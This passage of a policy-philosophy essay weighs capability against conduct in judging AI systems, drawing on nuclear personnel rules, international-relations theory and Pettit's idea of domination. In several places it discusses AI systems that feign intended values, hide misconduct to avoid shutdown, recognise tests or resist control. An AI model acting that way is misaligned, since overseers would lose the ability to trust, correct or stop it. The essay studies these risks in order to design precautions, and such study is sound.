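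A certifying official relies on this experience even when she knows little about a particular candidate. Suppose the military had certified 100,000 people and none had ever tried to misuse a weapon. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, the 95% upper limit on the share of people who would try is 3 in 100,000, and the next recruit comes from much the same population. If a company's 30 earlier AI models had all behaved well, the same rule would give a limit of 10% for the next one. Even that would be generous, since the new model may differ from its predecessors more than one recruit differs from another. (The figures are invented.)

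AI systems may differ from humans less than they seem to. The economist Robin Hanson argues in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) that developers will make AI systems think and act roughly like humans so that they can do jobs designed for humans. He accepts that these systems may behave strangely in unusual situations and deceive people when they can get away with it, but says humans do too, which is why people test and monitor each other. Grace adds that if humans learn many of their values from examples, as AI systems do, the two might end up with similar values.

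In *Joe Carlsmith*, an interview with the philosopher, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI to children. Parents punish children for saying things that conflict with their culture's values, and over time the children become like their parents. Patel says this seems to work by default and asks why it wouldn't work with AI. Carlsmith begins his answer with what someone might do if offered power, especially if they could take it without giving anything up. Children don't usually get that offer until their parents have seen a lot of how they behave.

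Grace's argument also includes a serious exception. If training accidentally produced a system that understood its situation and only pretended to have the intended values, its real values could be almost anything. The treacherous turn depends on this possibility, and there is no obvious reason to expect such deception to be as rare in AI systems as it is in airline pilots.

### Punishment

Perhaps people don't trust each other's motives as much as they think. According to Quillette, Hanson's view is that people rarely break the law or seize others' property by force mainly because they fear legal punishment and social disapproval, rather than out of altruism or morality. People who plan to seize wealth violently must also worry about being the next targets.

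If he is right, the main question is whether similar threats would work on an AI system. Prison and disgrace might mean nothing to it. A developer could threaten to shut it down or retrain it, but a system that cared about this might respond by hiding its misconduct better. Punishing one copy also may not deter the others.

Deterrence has the same weakness with humans in the worst cases. Someone who expects to die, as Lubitz did, has little to fear from a court, which is one reason institutions use locks and second officers as well as laws. Hanson also suggests extending the liability of companies that make and use AI to cover harms to outsiders, and perhaps requiring insurance, which could make those companies more careful. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, so liability is a better incentive to prevent ordinary accidents than mass harm.

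Economists call a version of this the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a shop owner, pays an agent, such as a manager, to act for her, and the agent may exploit her inability to see everything he does. Economists call the cost to her an "agency rent". In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson argues that fears of AI agents seizing control don't fit what economists have learned about such failures. He says elsewhere that the literature doesn't support the idea that agency rents grow with the gap in intelligence between principal and agent.

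Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined this argument in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*. They found similarities between AI risk and principal-agent problems, but the literature's models rarely include agents smarter than their principals, and their conclusions are sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. So the lack of support in the literature may only mean that economists haven't studied this case. Another reply to Hanson, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, considers the more practical question of whether institutions could detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents, and concludes that nobody can count on them to do so.

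### Copies and speed

The two-person rule is useful because two people seldom have the same bad intention at the same time. Let q be the chance that a given officer would join an unauthorised launch, and let ρ be the correlation between the two officers' dispositions, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are always the same. The chance that both would join is

q² + ρq(1 − q).

Suppose q, the chance that one officer would join, is 1 in 10,000. If two officers are independent, the chance that both would join is 1 in 100 million. If they are exact copies in the same situation, it is still 1 in 10,000, so adding the second copy provides no protection.

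Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance to about 1 in 100,000, which removes most of the benefit of the second officer. This applies to humans as well, since officers have similar training and may influence each other. Pairing two AI systems from different companies might also help less than hoped, because they may have learned from much of the same data. Pairing an AI system with a human would probably help more, provided the human could understand what the system was doing.

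The outcome in Petrov's case depended on differences between officers. He later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers, trained to give and obey orders, and that they were lucky he was on shift that night. If copies of one officer had staffed every shift, the outcome would have depended on whether that officer was like Petrov or more obedient, not on who was on duty. Copies share the original's disposition, good or bad, so establishing that the original is safe becomes more valuable as the number of copies grows.

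An AI system might also act too quickly for anyone to suspend it in time. When damaging information about a nuclear worker emerges, the Department of Defense allows officials to suspend the person for up to three months while they decide what to do, and to extend this to a year. That works because the person can't do anything dangerous in the meantime. An AI system with live access to a power grid might finish an attack before anyone had read the first alert. An operator could hold the system's commands until an engineer approved them, which would make it less useful, or have another program check them at the same speed, which would require trusting that program.

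### Testing, inspection and retraining

Some differences favour AI. A developer can put an AI system through 10,000 realistic emergencies, clearing its memory after each one so that it can't use earlier exercises to recognise later ones. The military can't do this with a missile officer. The developer can also change one detail at a time to find out what causes a bad decision, and can run these tests on a copy that has no access to anything dangerous.

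A developer can record everything a system writes and every command it gives, whereas a certifying official depends on interviews, records and colleagues' reports. Those sources can fail badly, as they did in the Germanwings case, where Lubitz's doctors knew things his employer did not. With the right access, researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, which nobody can do in a comparable way with a pilot. If they find a fault, they can retrain the model and test it again.

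Quillette reports that Hanson expects companies to do a great deal of testing, examining and retraining of their systems, because it is cheap and because they are liable for the damage and embarrassment those systems cause. The low cost is an advantage, but even a million tests are worth much less if the system recognises them as tests, internal examination is still crude, and retraining can teach a system to conceal a fault instead of fixing it. When the military moves a certified person to a new nuclear post, the new certifying official has to interview them. A developer has at least as much reason to re-examine a model it has retrained.

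These advantages may eventually make AI systems easier to trust than people. For now, they are a better reason to gather evidence about a system than to trust it without evidence, and they don't help with a system whose developer hasn't used them.

### How people judge humans and machines

The human comparison implies that the same standard should apply to AI systems and to people, but in practice people apply different standards. *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), by César Hidalgo and colleagues, describes experiments in which 5,904 people in the United States read about an action and judged it. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a version in which either a human or a machine had acted. The scenarios included an excavator accidentally digging up a grave and a failed attempt to save a town from a tsunami.

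In experiments, people judged humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They were less forgiving of machines after accidents, particularly those that caused physical harm. They tended to judge humans more harshly for unfairness, however, so they weren't simply favoring their own kind. They also saw humans as having either a lot of intention or very little, while their ratings of machines' intentions fell in a narrower range.

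Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested this again with 625 people in the UK and found a similar pattern with smaller effects. Each participant judged nine actions by "Alice", who was either a human or one of four kinds of machine. The researchers then modelled how wrong an action seemed (W) as a function of how harmful (H) and how intentional (I) it seemed:

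W = B₀ + B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI.

The last term lets harm count for more when it seems deliberate. With harm and intention each ranging from 0 to 1, the estimated coefficients imply the following ratings.

| | Human | Machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greatest harm, no intention | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Greatest harm, full intention | 0.96 | 0.91 |

Intention therefore adds about 0.60 to how wrong people judge a very harmful act to be when a human does it, but only about 0.37 when a machine does the same thing. The model accounted for about half the variation in judgements of humans and about a quarter for machines, so judgements of machines also depended on much that the researchers didn't measure.

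Zhang and colleagues changed a few words in the descriptions of the machines to make them seem more or less able to plan and act, or more or less able to feel. People judged a machine more as they would judge a human when it seemed better at planning and acting, but not when it seemed more able to feel.

These experiments are about harm that has already happened, mostly on a small scale, so they don't show how people react to a dangerous capability that nobody has used. They also don't show which standard is right. If you can't tell what a machine intends, it may be sensible to judge it by what it does. But Hidalgo warns in *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, a Scientific American article, that people tend to compare AI with perfection instead of with a human who does the same thing and gets the same result. People may also err in the opposite direction, by giving a system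 that plans well the benefit of the doubt they give to humans with good intentions, before anyone has evidence about the system's intentions.

One misbehaving AI system may affect how people see the rest. *The AI Double Standard* (2024), subtitled "Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One", reports that people saw an assistant as more immoral after it acted immorally, whether it was a chatbot or a human, but that the effect was larger for the chatbot. Judging other AI systems by the actions of one is reasonable if they are copies of the same model, but much less so if a different company trained them differently.

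### Does the argument condemn everyone with power?

Grace criticises the argument that very capable AI systems will pursue goals, that those goals will probably be bad for humans, and that the systems will be able to take control of the future. She argues that this reasoning must contain a mistake, because it would lead to an absurd conclusion about corporations. Corporations also pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and together they can do far more than any individual, yet people don't generally expect them to end humanity.

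Grace considers the reply that corporations differ from AI because they consist of humans who can restrain them, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough to be as dangerous. She says that if this is the reason, the argument about AI needs to mention it. This is reasonable, and it is why the differences between humans and AI systems matter so much. Someone who thinks AI is more dangerous than a corporation has to show that nothing inside the AI restrains it the way employees can restrain a corporation by refusing, leaking or resigning.

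The argument from capability in the first section has a more modest conclusion, that a dangerous capability gives some reason for fear even when its holder behaves well. This conclusion isn't absurd when applied to corporations. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Governments inspect chemical plants with clean records because of the harm such plants could do. Grace's objection is therefore stronger against confident predictions of doom than against precaution.

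Carlsmith finds a similar problem in arguments that an AI system's values must match human values exactly, since a system that pursued slightly wrong values with enormous power would make the world almost worthless. But humans' values also differ. Some people would be happy to repeat one perfect experience forever, and others would find that horrifying. If any small difference is fatal, then almost every human would be a disaster as ruler of the universe by the standards of almost every other. Carried far enough, the reasoning would lead someone to distrust even their own future self, whose values might change after reading a book.

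Carlsmith doesn't accept that extreme conclusion. He thinks many humans would do quite well by each other's standards, and that the problem shows people are asking the wrong question. Humans have never had identical values. They live together partly through shared norms and partly through checks and balances that keep anyone from gaining unlimited power. On this view, a person can be safe to live beside without being safe to put in charge of everything, and the same may be true of an AI system.

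But this is limited comfort, as Carlsmith acknowledges, because AI might upset the balance. Having many competing AI systems instead of one dictator isn't enough, because they could all treat people badly if none of them cared about humans and humans had nothing to offer them and no way to resist. He concludes that goodness needs enough power to protect itself.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that adding powerful beings with different values can't be bad in itself, because ordinary population growth does that too. Each new person slightly reduces everyone else's share of power, yet few people would prefer a world of 800 million to one of 8 billion for that reason. The reader allowed that AI systems could still be dangerous if they were warlike, poorly integrated into human culture, or inclined to form a coalition against humans. These are the right conditions to examine, but they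 partly concern propensities, which are hard to measure.

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson extends the comparison to future humans. He argues that human culture has always changed as technology has, and that both will probably change much faster in the next century. Even without AI, our descendants may therefore have more power than we have and values we would dislike. He noticed that people who answered his questions about this worried far more about AI than about their descendants. They assumed their descendants would have more in common with them, but couldn't explain much about why.

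They may have had a better reason than they could put into words. Humans have raised many generations of children whose values differed from their own, and those children have mostly not killed them. Humans have no comparable experience with AI. Still, Hanson's observation shows that unfamiliar values alone do not make the case against AI, and that a critic who would accept rapid change from human descendants needs to say which danger AI adds.

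### Precaution without wrongdoing

Restricting an AI system as a precaution makes it less useful. If the system has moral status, meaning that its interests matter for their own sake, restricting it when it has done nothing wrong might also wrong it, as locking up an innocent person would wrong that person. Nobody knows whether any current system has moral status, and serious people disagree about what would settle the question.

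The nearest human comparison is preventive detention, in which a state holds someone because of what they might do. Most legal systems allow it only in limited cases, such as holding some defendants before trial. One objection is that it treats people as hazards to manage, even though they can choose to obey the law. Another is that most people predicted to commit a rare act would not commit it.

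Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of dangerous people and 5% of harmless ones. If officials test 100,000 people, they will flag 90 of the 100 dangerous people and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 98% of the people they flag will be harmless. Imprisoning everyone flagged on this evidence would be outrageous, but it might be reasonable to keep them all away from nuclear weapons, since the harmless ones would lose a particular job and not their freedom.

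The military takes roughly this view. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Assurance* (2016), removal from nuclear duties is "neither a punitive measure nor the basis for disciplinary action", and doesn't necessarily count against a person for other work. A person who loses certification receives written reasons, and a more senior official reviews the decision. According to ClearanceJobs, the Army and Navy let people submit a written rebuttal, the Navy also allows an appeal, and people can apply to return if the reason for their removal no longer exists.

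Suspicion can still badly harm innocent people. Before the FBI settled on Ivins, it spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the attorney general publicly called a "person of interest". Hatfill had nothing to do with the anthrax letters. He lost his job, and the government later paid him a multimillion-dollar settlement. Officials caused this harm by publicly treating a man with relevant expertise as a likely murderer, not by running security checks on laboratory workers.

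Some precautions for AI resemble removal from nuclear duties. If the electricity company keeps its system off the live grid, or requires an engineer to approve its commands, the system seems to have no grounds for complaint, even if it has moral status. Human engineers have no right to unsupervised control of a grid either. Deleting the system, or confining it permanently with nothing to do, would be more like detention, or worse.

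Testing and retraining are among the best reasons to think that AI systems could become more trustworthy than people, but it would be monstrous to put a human through thousands of deceptive emergencies, erase her memory each time and then alter her personality. If an AI system had comparable interests, the measures that produce the best evidence about it could also wrong it most. That possibility doesn't justify leaving a dangerous system untested, but it gives developers a reason to prefer tests that reveal as much without apparent distress.

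Hanson thinks fear of AI could itself create danger. In Quillette, he warns against "othering" AI systems, meaning singling them out as a group to distrust and dominate. He argues that systems capable of resenting enslavement might revolt if humans enslaved them, and that the main danger is that people would be too afraid to free them. He also thinks humans would lose little by freeing them, because competition among easily copied AI workers would keep their wages low.

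His reasoning about wages leaves out the most important drawback in this debate, that a free system with a capability for mass harm would be under fewer safeguards. It also assumes that the system has something like resentment. But he has a sensible point if AI systems are expected to have interests of their own. If a system could earn wider permissions through good conduct, it would have a reason to behave well, which it would lack if it expected permanent confinement whatever it did.

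Quarantine may be a better model than detention. A public health authority can isolate someone with an infection, even though they have done nothing wrong, if the danger is serious and no milder measure would work. In return, the authority owes them decent conditions, regular review and release when the danger has passed. An AI developer could follow the same principles by restricting only the access that makes a capability dangerous and reviewing the restriction when its evidence or safeguards improve. If it withdrew a system altogether, it could store the weights instead of deleting them, so that it could run the system again if the decision turned out to be wrong.

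## How states and political philosophers judge power that is not used

A military can interview, test and remove a missile officer, but states have no comparable authority above them. A government worried about a neighbour's army has to judge it from outside, and a neighbour planning an attack will try to look peaceful. Overseers would be in a similar position with an AI system they could not easily restrain. Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether a rival's capabilities or its intentions should count for more.

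### Capability multiplied by intent

In "Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma", an article from 1958, the political scientist J. David Singer wrote the threat that one state sees in another as a product:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent.

If either capability or intent is zero, so is the threat. The United States could overrun Canada, but for most of the past century Canadians put its intent close to zero and left the border largely undefended. The formula resembles the one for expected harm, but because both factors are a government's estimates, it describes what states fear, which may differ from the danger they are in.

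Singer worried that governments would not keep the two estimates separate. When suspicion is high, a government takes a rival's weapons as evidence that the rival means to use them. Suppose it puts the rival's capability at 10 and its intent at 0.1, for a threat of 1. If the rival doubles its arsenal, and the government doubles its estimate of intent only because of this, the threat rises to 4 instead of 2, because the government has counted capability twice. Someone would make the same mistake by treating an AI system's skill at breaking into browsers as a sign of bad motives, since the system showed that skill because evaluators asked it to.

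### The case for judging by capability

Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) starts from five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state has some power to attack others, no state can be certain of another's intentions, states want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. He concludes that states fear each other, rely on themselves for protection and try to gain power relative to their rivals. He doesn't assume that states are aggressive, because even if a rival is reliably peaceful, others can't be sure that it is.

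Intentions can also change faster than weapons do. In 2025, President Trump repeatedly said that Canada should become the 51st US state, and many Canadians began to describe the United States as a threat, although its army was not much stronger than the year before. A government that waits for clear signs of hostility may not have time to build an army. Retraining can change an AI system's disposition as quickly as a government's intentions can change.

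*The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* supports Mearsheimer's view, arguing that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behaviour reliably shows what it intends. Restraint is ambiguous because a state, like an AI system, could be holding back only until it is strong enough to turn on others.

Mearsheimer assumes that governments are uncertain about each other's intentions. *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?* (Slenzok, 2025) argues that this assumption is either untenable or too weak to support his conclusions. If it means only that nobody can be 100% certain, it is true, but a government may still be 99.9% sure of one neighbour and 60% sure of another, and then it has no reason to treat them alike. If it means that governments know nothing useful about each other's intentions, it would justify treating all neighbours alike, but it is false.

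A defender of Mearsheimer can reply that a state may not survive its first mistake, so even a 0.1% doubt about another state's intentions matters. That is reasonable for nuclear war, but the argument then depends on the probability and severity of harm, and evidence of good intentions lowers the probability.

### Why five weapons can worry a state more than 500

If capability were all that mattered, states would form alliances against whichever state was strongest. The political scientist Stephen Walt argues that they form them against the most threatening state instead. In his *balance-of-threat* theory, threat depends on four factors:

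- aggregate power, such as population, industry and armed forces
- proximity, since a nearby state can attack more easily
- offensive capability, meaning forces suited to attacking other countries
- perceived aggressive intentions

Walt tested his balance-of-threat theory on the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan and found that it explained them better than power alone did. The theory also explains why most of Western Europe sided with the United States in the Cold War, even though the United States was richer than the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was closer, had a huge army suited to invasion, and seemed more aggressive.

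Three of Walt's four factors concern what a state could do, and one concerns what it wants. Proximity is similar to an AI system's affordances, since access to the live power grid brings the system closer to the people it could harm. Walt's theory therefore still gives capability a large role, even though it rejects judging states by their power alone. However, Walt offers no formula for weighing the factors.

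In *Constructing International Politics* (1995), a reply to Mearsheimer, Alexander Wendt observes that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones, because the British are friends and the North Koreans are not. The example shows that fear does not depend on capability alone. On his view, weapons get their meaning from the shared understandings between states.

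Capability still matters in this example. The United States would worry more if North Korea had 500 weapons, and much less if it had none. In the 1970s, the United States pressed even its friends South Korea and Taiwan to give up work towards nuclear weapons. It also has unusually good reasons to trust Britain. The two countries have fought wars together and shared intelligence for generations, and British submarines carry missiles from a stock that Britain shares with the US Navy. Nobody has that kind of history with a new AI system, so anyone who wants to treat one like a British missile has to explain what could replace that history as a basis for trust.

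Governments can also misread the evidence they have. Keren Yarhi-Milo points out that the twentieth century might have gone differently if British leaders had understood Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s. Her research found that political leaders often rely on vivid personal impressions, while intelligence agencies concentrate on the weapons they are good at counting. An AI company could easily divide in the same way, with executives won over by talking to a system and testers focused on its scores.

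### How fear of capability can cause a conflict

A *security dilemma* arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. They then take steps to protect themselves, which makes the first state's fears seem justified. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) used game theory to show how this can happen between states that both prefer peace.

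Suppose two neighbours are each deciding whether to arm, and each values the possible outcomes like this (the figures are invented):

| | Neighbour holds back | Neighbour arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Arm | 3 | 2 |

Suppose two neighbouring states must each decide whether to arm. Both do best if both hold back, which is worth 4 to each. If both arm, each gets 2. If only one arms, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If r is the chance that the neighbour will hold back, holding back is worth 4r on average and arming is worth 3r + 2(1 − r), so holding back is better only if r is above two-thirds. A peaceful state that is only 60% sure that its equally peaceful neighbour will hold back will therefore arm. When the neighbour sees this, it will become less sure that the first state is peaceful.

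Jervis thought the danger was greatest when attack is easier than defence and states cannot tell each other's offensive weapons from defensive ones. Cyber skills seem hard to classify in this way, since an AI system that can find flaws in substation software can help to repair them or exploit them. A government that learned its neighbour had such a system might start building attack tools, even if the neighbour wanted the system only for repairs.

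The dilemma arises only when a second party notices precautions and reacts to them, as rival states and companies do. An AI system might too, if it had aims of its own and expected people to shut it down however it behaved. This is a reason to prefer precautions that a well-behaved system would have little reason to resist, such as logging its commands. It doesn't justify taking none, because in the table the state that holds back alone gets the worst outcome.

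### Signals, inspectors and states that could build a bomb

A promise of peace is weak evidence because an aggressor would make it too. A *costly signal*, such as letting in inspectors or destroying weapons, is an action that a state with hostile plans would be much less likely to take because it would interfere with those plans.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its neighbour is secretly building a nuclear bomb, and that 80% of peaceful states would accept thorough inspections but only 10% of bomb-builders would. If the neighbour accepts, the chance falls to about 3%. If it refuses, the chance rises to about 53%, which is alarming but far from proof. Iraq obstructed inspectors for much of the 1990s, but the US-led coalition that invaded in 2003 didn't find the stockpiles it expected.

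Governments have had to judge unused nuclear capability for decades, because much of the technology that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. *Nuclear latency* is the condition of a state that could build a bomb but has not. Japan, the usual example, has more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses 8 kilograms as the rough amount needed for one bomb, so on paper Japan has enough for about a thousand. Most governments tolerate this, partly because Japan has accepted intrusive inspections for many years and partly because its alliance with the United States gives it less need for a bomb.

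By mid-2025, Iran had about 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. That March, US intelligence agencies had said that Iran was not building a weapon. In June, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites anyway. Walt and Wendt explain the contrast with Japan better than a simple count of material does. But the bombing also shows that governments will sometimes attack a capability before anyone has shown that its owner has decided to use it. If the bombing persuaded Iranian leaders that only a weapon would make them safe, it increased the danger in the way Jervis described.

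Nuclear inspectors count material, check seals and cameras, and try to detect any diversion before a state could finish a weapon. Early detection gives other governments time to respond, so they have less need to guess the state's intentions, which inspectors can't see. This works because a state that could build a bomb but hasn't would still need time to build it.

The electricity company's AI system may need to build very little before it could attack. If it can write the attack and has access to the live network, it is more like a state with finished missiles, and an inspection might come too late to stop it. Keeping the system off the network restores some of the delay before an attack, because somebody would have to connect it first.

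Inspectors can also look in the wrong places. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared sites, and the agency later sought much wider access. A developer that lets outsiders test only the models it selects leaves a similar gap.

### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit objects to unused power for a reason that, unlike those given so far, doesn't depend on the chance that somebody will use it. He works in the republican tradition of political thought, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the US party. The Romans contrasted a free citizen with a slave, who depended on a master's will however much leeway the master allowed.

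Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, says a person suffers *domination* in a choice when another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or deceiving the person about it. His example is an employer who can fire people for their political opinions. A tolerant employer may let employees speak freely at election time, but they still speak with the employer's permission, which Pettit would call latitude rather than liberty.

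The argument about the kind master then runs:

1. A person is free in a choice only if nobody else has an unchecked power to interfere in it.
2. A kind master who never interferes still has that power.
3. So a person with a kind master is unfree.

Pettit's earlier work supports the first step. He pointed out that if freedom were just the absence of interference, slaves could make themselves free by flattering their masters into leaving them alone, yet having to flatter someone is a sign of being unfree.

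Pettit objects only to some kinds of power, and his main concern is with basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. He thinks people have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. Laws can provide this protection, and sometimes social norms are enough. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, explains that freedom in this sense requires more than going through life unimpeded. It also allows some interference, such as a tax that citizens control through fair institutions, which doesn't dominate them.

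### Does a merely possible interference take freedom away?

In *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, Kramer (2010) defends a rival account, *negative liberty*. A person is free to do something if she is able to do it, and unfree to do it if other people's actions, or their dispositions to act, prevent her from doing what she could otherwise do. On this account, a power that its owner is not disposed to use does not make anyone unfree.

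In earlier work, Kramer imagined a giant who is stronger and cleverer than everyone else in his community. He could easily rule them all, but he hates the idea and leaves to live alone. Pettit's account seems to imply that the giant dominates everyone else, whereas Kramer thinks the others have lost no freedom.

Kramer and Ian Carter, another defender of negative liberty, argue that their view already explains what is wrong with ordinary domination. Suppose a worker's employer would fire her for criticising the company. She can criticise it or keep her job, but she can't do both. She has lost that combination of options even if she stays silent and the employer never acts. A worker whose employer wouldn't mind has lost much less. In *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008), Carter also considers whether power and unfreedom are distinct but usually occur together, which would explain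 why the two camps agree about so many cases.

The slave with a very kind master is the difficulty for Kramer and Carter. Goldwater notes they concede that interference with a slave is a matter of probability, not a conceptual necessity. If unfreedom depends on that probability, a slave whose master could be relied on completely not to interfere would lose very little freedom through the master's power. *Being Free, Feeling Free* describes how such a view would also, awkwardly, treat the fear of attack as irrational in societies where violent attacks are rare.

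Pettit replies that his critics confuse two kinds of possibility. One is that an agent who exists now can interfere with you if it chooses to. The other is that some agent may one day acquire such a power. Only the first is domination, and it is a fact about the actual world even if the agent never interferes. You have less reason to worry as interference becomes less likely, but you still have a complaint about being under the agent's power.

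This is a good answer to the charge that Pettit objects to imaginary harms, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the giant. Kramer can agree that the giant's power is real and still deny that it makes anyone unfree. The example is also unusually easy for Kramer because the giant has gone away. If the giant lived in the village square and everyone took care to keep him in a good mood, more people would probably side with Pettit.

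Pettit adds that an agent can dominate others only if it knows about its power. So an AI system with a dangerous skill that neither it nor anyone else has discovered would not yet be dominating people, though it might later.

### A benevolent system that nobody could stop

Pettit writes about people and states, but he defines an agent broadly, as a system that can reliably pursue a goal as circumstances vary, guided by its representations of those circumstances. A capable AI system could meet that definition. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has applied Pettit's ideas to a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. He argues that even a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, as a kind owner dominates a pet, because it could interfere with them whenever it wanted and they would have no way to overthrow it.

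In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) compares building a superintelligence to boarding a plane. People board planes because they will probably arrive safely, even though the worst outcome is a crash. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they could refuse to board without knowing the odds, provided that staying home was no worse. Similarly, if domination is the best outcome people can hope for from a superintelligence, and it is bad enough, there is a case against building one that doesn't require estimating the chance of catastrophe.

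Luck doubts that domination would be so bad. He points out that Sparrow's reasoning applies equally to God, who would be more powerful than any AI and impossible to overthrow. Anyone who accepts that reasoning should therefore hope that there is no God, not even a perfectly good one, and many people would reject that conclusion.

Luck also compares two futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity become rich and decadent, and people decide to attack other civilisations to protect their luxuries. They go ahead in the first future, because the AI can't act against human interests, but in the second the AI stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better, although the AI in it dominates humanity. Parents also have some power of this kind over their children. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing it entirely would deprive children of more important things, such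 as adequate care. He concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with somebody being able to interfere for the right reasons.

Luck's examples show that other goods can outweigh freedom from domination, but they don't show that a good ruler doesn't dominate. He also assumes that the ruler is good. He can include goodness in the definition of God, but people would need evidence that an AI is good, and its good conduct alone might not be enough. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. The power of parents is more reassuring because courts can intervene and children grow up.

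Developers might try to solve the problem by building a system that could not want to harm people. According to Luck, Sparrow doubts that such a system would be a genuine agent. Luck answers that a decent person can't form the desire to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks that makes her less of an agent. It is harder to say whether a permanently good will would end the domination. Pettit judges power by what an agent could do if its will turned against you, and this system's will could not turn. But people would still have no control over the system, and if its developers had given it the wrong values, nobody could correct those values.

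Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, tests the idea of giving a superintelligence a limited role in government against six conditions, including accountability, non-domination, and the ability to correct or shut it down. He finds structural failures on four. Better institutions might fix two of these, but he thinks the other two, non-domination and the need for publicly understandable reasons, call for new political theory.

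Existing theories are limited because they assume that rulers and the people they rule have roughly similar minds. Citizens can contest a decision only if they can tell when it is arbitrary, and they may not be able to if they can't follow the reasoning behind it. Rost also argues that safeguards which normally work independently would start to fail together, because each relies on the same human ability to oversee the system.

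Pettit's argument has less force against systems that people can still control. The electricity company can switch its system off, so the power to black out the region belongs mainly to the company, and regulators and courts can restrain the company. If the company lost the ability to stop the system, a republican would object to the system's power, even after a million perfect repairs, until there was a reliable way to shut it down. Someone who agrees with Kramer and Carter would instead ask how likely the system was to interfere.

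## Choosing what a capability should trigger

Whichever account of power is right, the electricity company has to decide whether to connect its system to the live grid. It could decide on capability alone and keep any system that could black out the region off the grid, or decide on conduct alone and connect any system with a good record. Or it could scale its requirements with capability, requiring stronger evidence of good conduct, stronger safeguards, or both for systems that could do more damage.

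### What each rule gets wrong

Suppose the company has four systems with equally clean repair records. Two would do damage if they got a good opportunity, and two would not. In each pair, one could at worst shut down a single substation for an hour, while the other could black out the region for weeks. The company knows what each system could do, but not which ones would do damage.

| | Capability alone | Conduct alone | Capability sets the evidence |
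| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless, low capability | Connect | Connect | Connect |
| Harmful, low capability | Connect (small loss) | Connect (small loss) | Connect (small loss) |
| Harmless, high capability | Refuse (lost benefits) | Connect | Wait for more evidence (some lost benefits) |
| Harmful, high capability | Refuse | Connect (blackout) | Refuse, unless the extra checks miss the problem |

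All three rules let the weak harmful system through. Some customers lose power for an hour, and the company finds the cause and removes the system.

Acting on capability alone goes wrong when the capable system is harmless. Customers wait longer for repairs and may never learn that they could have had them sooner. In medicine, such delays can kill people. Amodei (2026) mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived only a few years later.

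This rule can make an attack more likely. If the company refuses to use the system, flaws in the company's control software may stay unfixed, and an attacker with a different system could exploit them. A developer can reduce this risk by giving a capable model to the people who defend essential services before releasing it to anyone else.

False alarms are another drawback. The Blaze's opinion piece *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) describes how OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because of worries about fake news, impersonation and spam. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and little of the feared harm occurred. This is a good reason to ask for evidence of a dangerous skill before restricting a model, but a mistaken warning about GPT-2 is weak evidence about the danger of models that can break into well-protected computers.

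Acting on conduct alone goes wrong with the harmful, capable system. The harm falls on the people who lose power, most of whom had no say in whether the company used the system. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal for US federal law, comes fairly close to this rule. It relies on the courts to compensate people after they are harmed, and it requires developers to disclose how they test for and reduce risks, but it doesn't regulate development itself. That would work well for the two weak systems, since the company could easily pay for an hour's outage, but badly for a long blackout that cost more than the company had.

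### How capability can set the standard of evidence

The third rule is easier to assess with numbers. Let q be the chance, given all the evidence, that a system is harmful. Let B be the benefit of connecting a harmless system and L the loss from connecting a harmful one. Connecting the system is worthwhile on average if (1 − q)B is greater than qL, which means

q < B / (B + L).

For the weak system, suppose that B and L are both $10 million. The company should then connect it if q is below 50%. For the capable system, suppose that B is $100 million and L is $10 billion. Now q has to be below about 1%. (These figures are invented.)

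In an earlier example, a long clean record left a 2.2% chance that a system was badly disposed but patient. That chance would be low enough for the weak system but not for the capable one. The internal examination that lowered it to 0.9% would be barely enough for the capable one. Alternatively, the company could have an engineer approve every command. If that reduced the possible loss to $1 billion, q would only have to be below 9%, and the clean record would be enough.

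A rule based on capability alone ignores q, so no amount of evidence could get the capable system connected. A rule based on conduct alone sets the same limit on q whatever L is. The third rule avoids both problems, but it depends on estimates of q that may be badly wrong, and a system that is good at passing checks could still get through. The developer also has to pay for the evidence, and customers have to wait for it.

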